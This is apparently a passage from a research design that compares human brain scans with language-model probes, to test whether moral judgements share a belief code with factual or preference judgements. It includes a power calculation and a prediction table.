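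The answer buttons should swap sides at random, as they did for Bruns and colleagues. Models need a similar precaution. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers to moral questions. Each model should therefore judge every statement under several sets of labels, and the researchers should discard any verdict that depends on the labels.

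For each person, the classifier would train on 80 facts and be tested on 80 moral statements. If it were only guessing, its accuracy for one person would vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of √(0.25 ÷ 80), or 5.6 percentage points. The standard error of the average over 40 people would be about 0.9 points, so a true accuracy of 55 percent would be easy to detect, even allowing for some extra variation between people. A model's probe should train on several thousand other facts, with the shared statements kept for testing.

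The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Accepted minus rejected | Classifier trained on facts works on | Removing the fact direction from a model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and morals share a belief code | Positive for facts and morals | Morals but not preferences | Verdicts on facts and morals |
| One signal tracks agreement with anything | Positive for all three | Morals and preferences | All verdicts |
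| Morals share a code with preferences only | Could be positive for all three | Neither | Verdicts on facts |
| The signal tracks only confidence or pleasantness | Near zero for all three | Nothing, not even new facts | Few verdicts |

Cross-decoding can separate general agreement from a code that morals share only with preferences. The acceptance contrast can't, because both allow a positive result for all three kinds. In the third row, a classifier trained on preferences should also work on morals, which would rule out that the moral data are just too noisy.

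The design also tests whether thinking about minds explains the content contrast. If it does, the dmPFC should respond about as strongly to the fact about lonely people as to the moral claim about the grieving colleague, and more strongly to both than to either statement about pollution. The equivalent test in a model is whether a probe for "moral or factual" still works when both kinds of statement mention minds. It probably would, because a model can also use words such as "wrong" to tell them apart, so it would be useful to remove such words from part of the test set.

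Preferences create a difficulty that matching can't remove, because someone who agrees that burnt toast tastes bad may be reporting a belief about their own tastes. If a classifier trained on facts worked on morals and preferences, a cognitivist could say that it had detected belief in all three cases. It would help to add trials with no statement to accept, in which participants choose between two snacks or two ways to spend an afternoon, and models choose between two tasks, as in the experiment by Gilg and colleagues. If the classifier also distinguished chosen options from rejected ones, the code would extend beyond accepting statements to favoring things in general.

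The causal test can be run only on models. Patients with vmPFC damage could judge the same statements, but an injury can't erase a single direction, so a result from the last column of the table would apply only to models.

People and models might also show different patterns of overlap. If a classifier trained on facts worked on morals but not preferences in models, and on both in people, the models would separate morals from preferences in a way that human brain activity, at the resolution of fMRI, does not. A distinction that appeared in human scans but not in models trained on human text would be more informative about people, because it would be one that the text alone doesn't teach.
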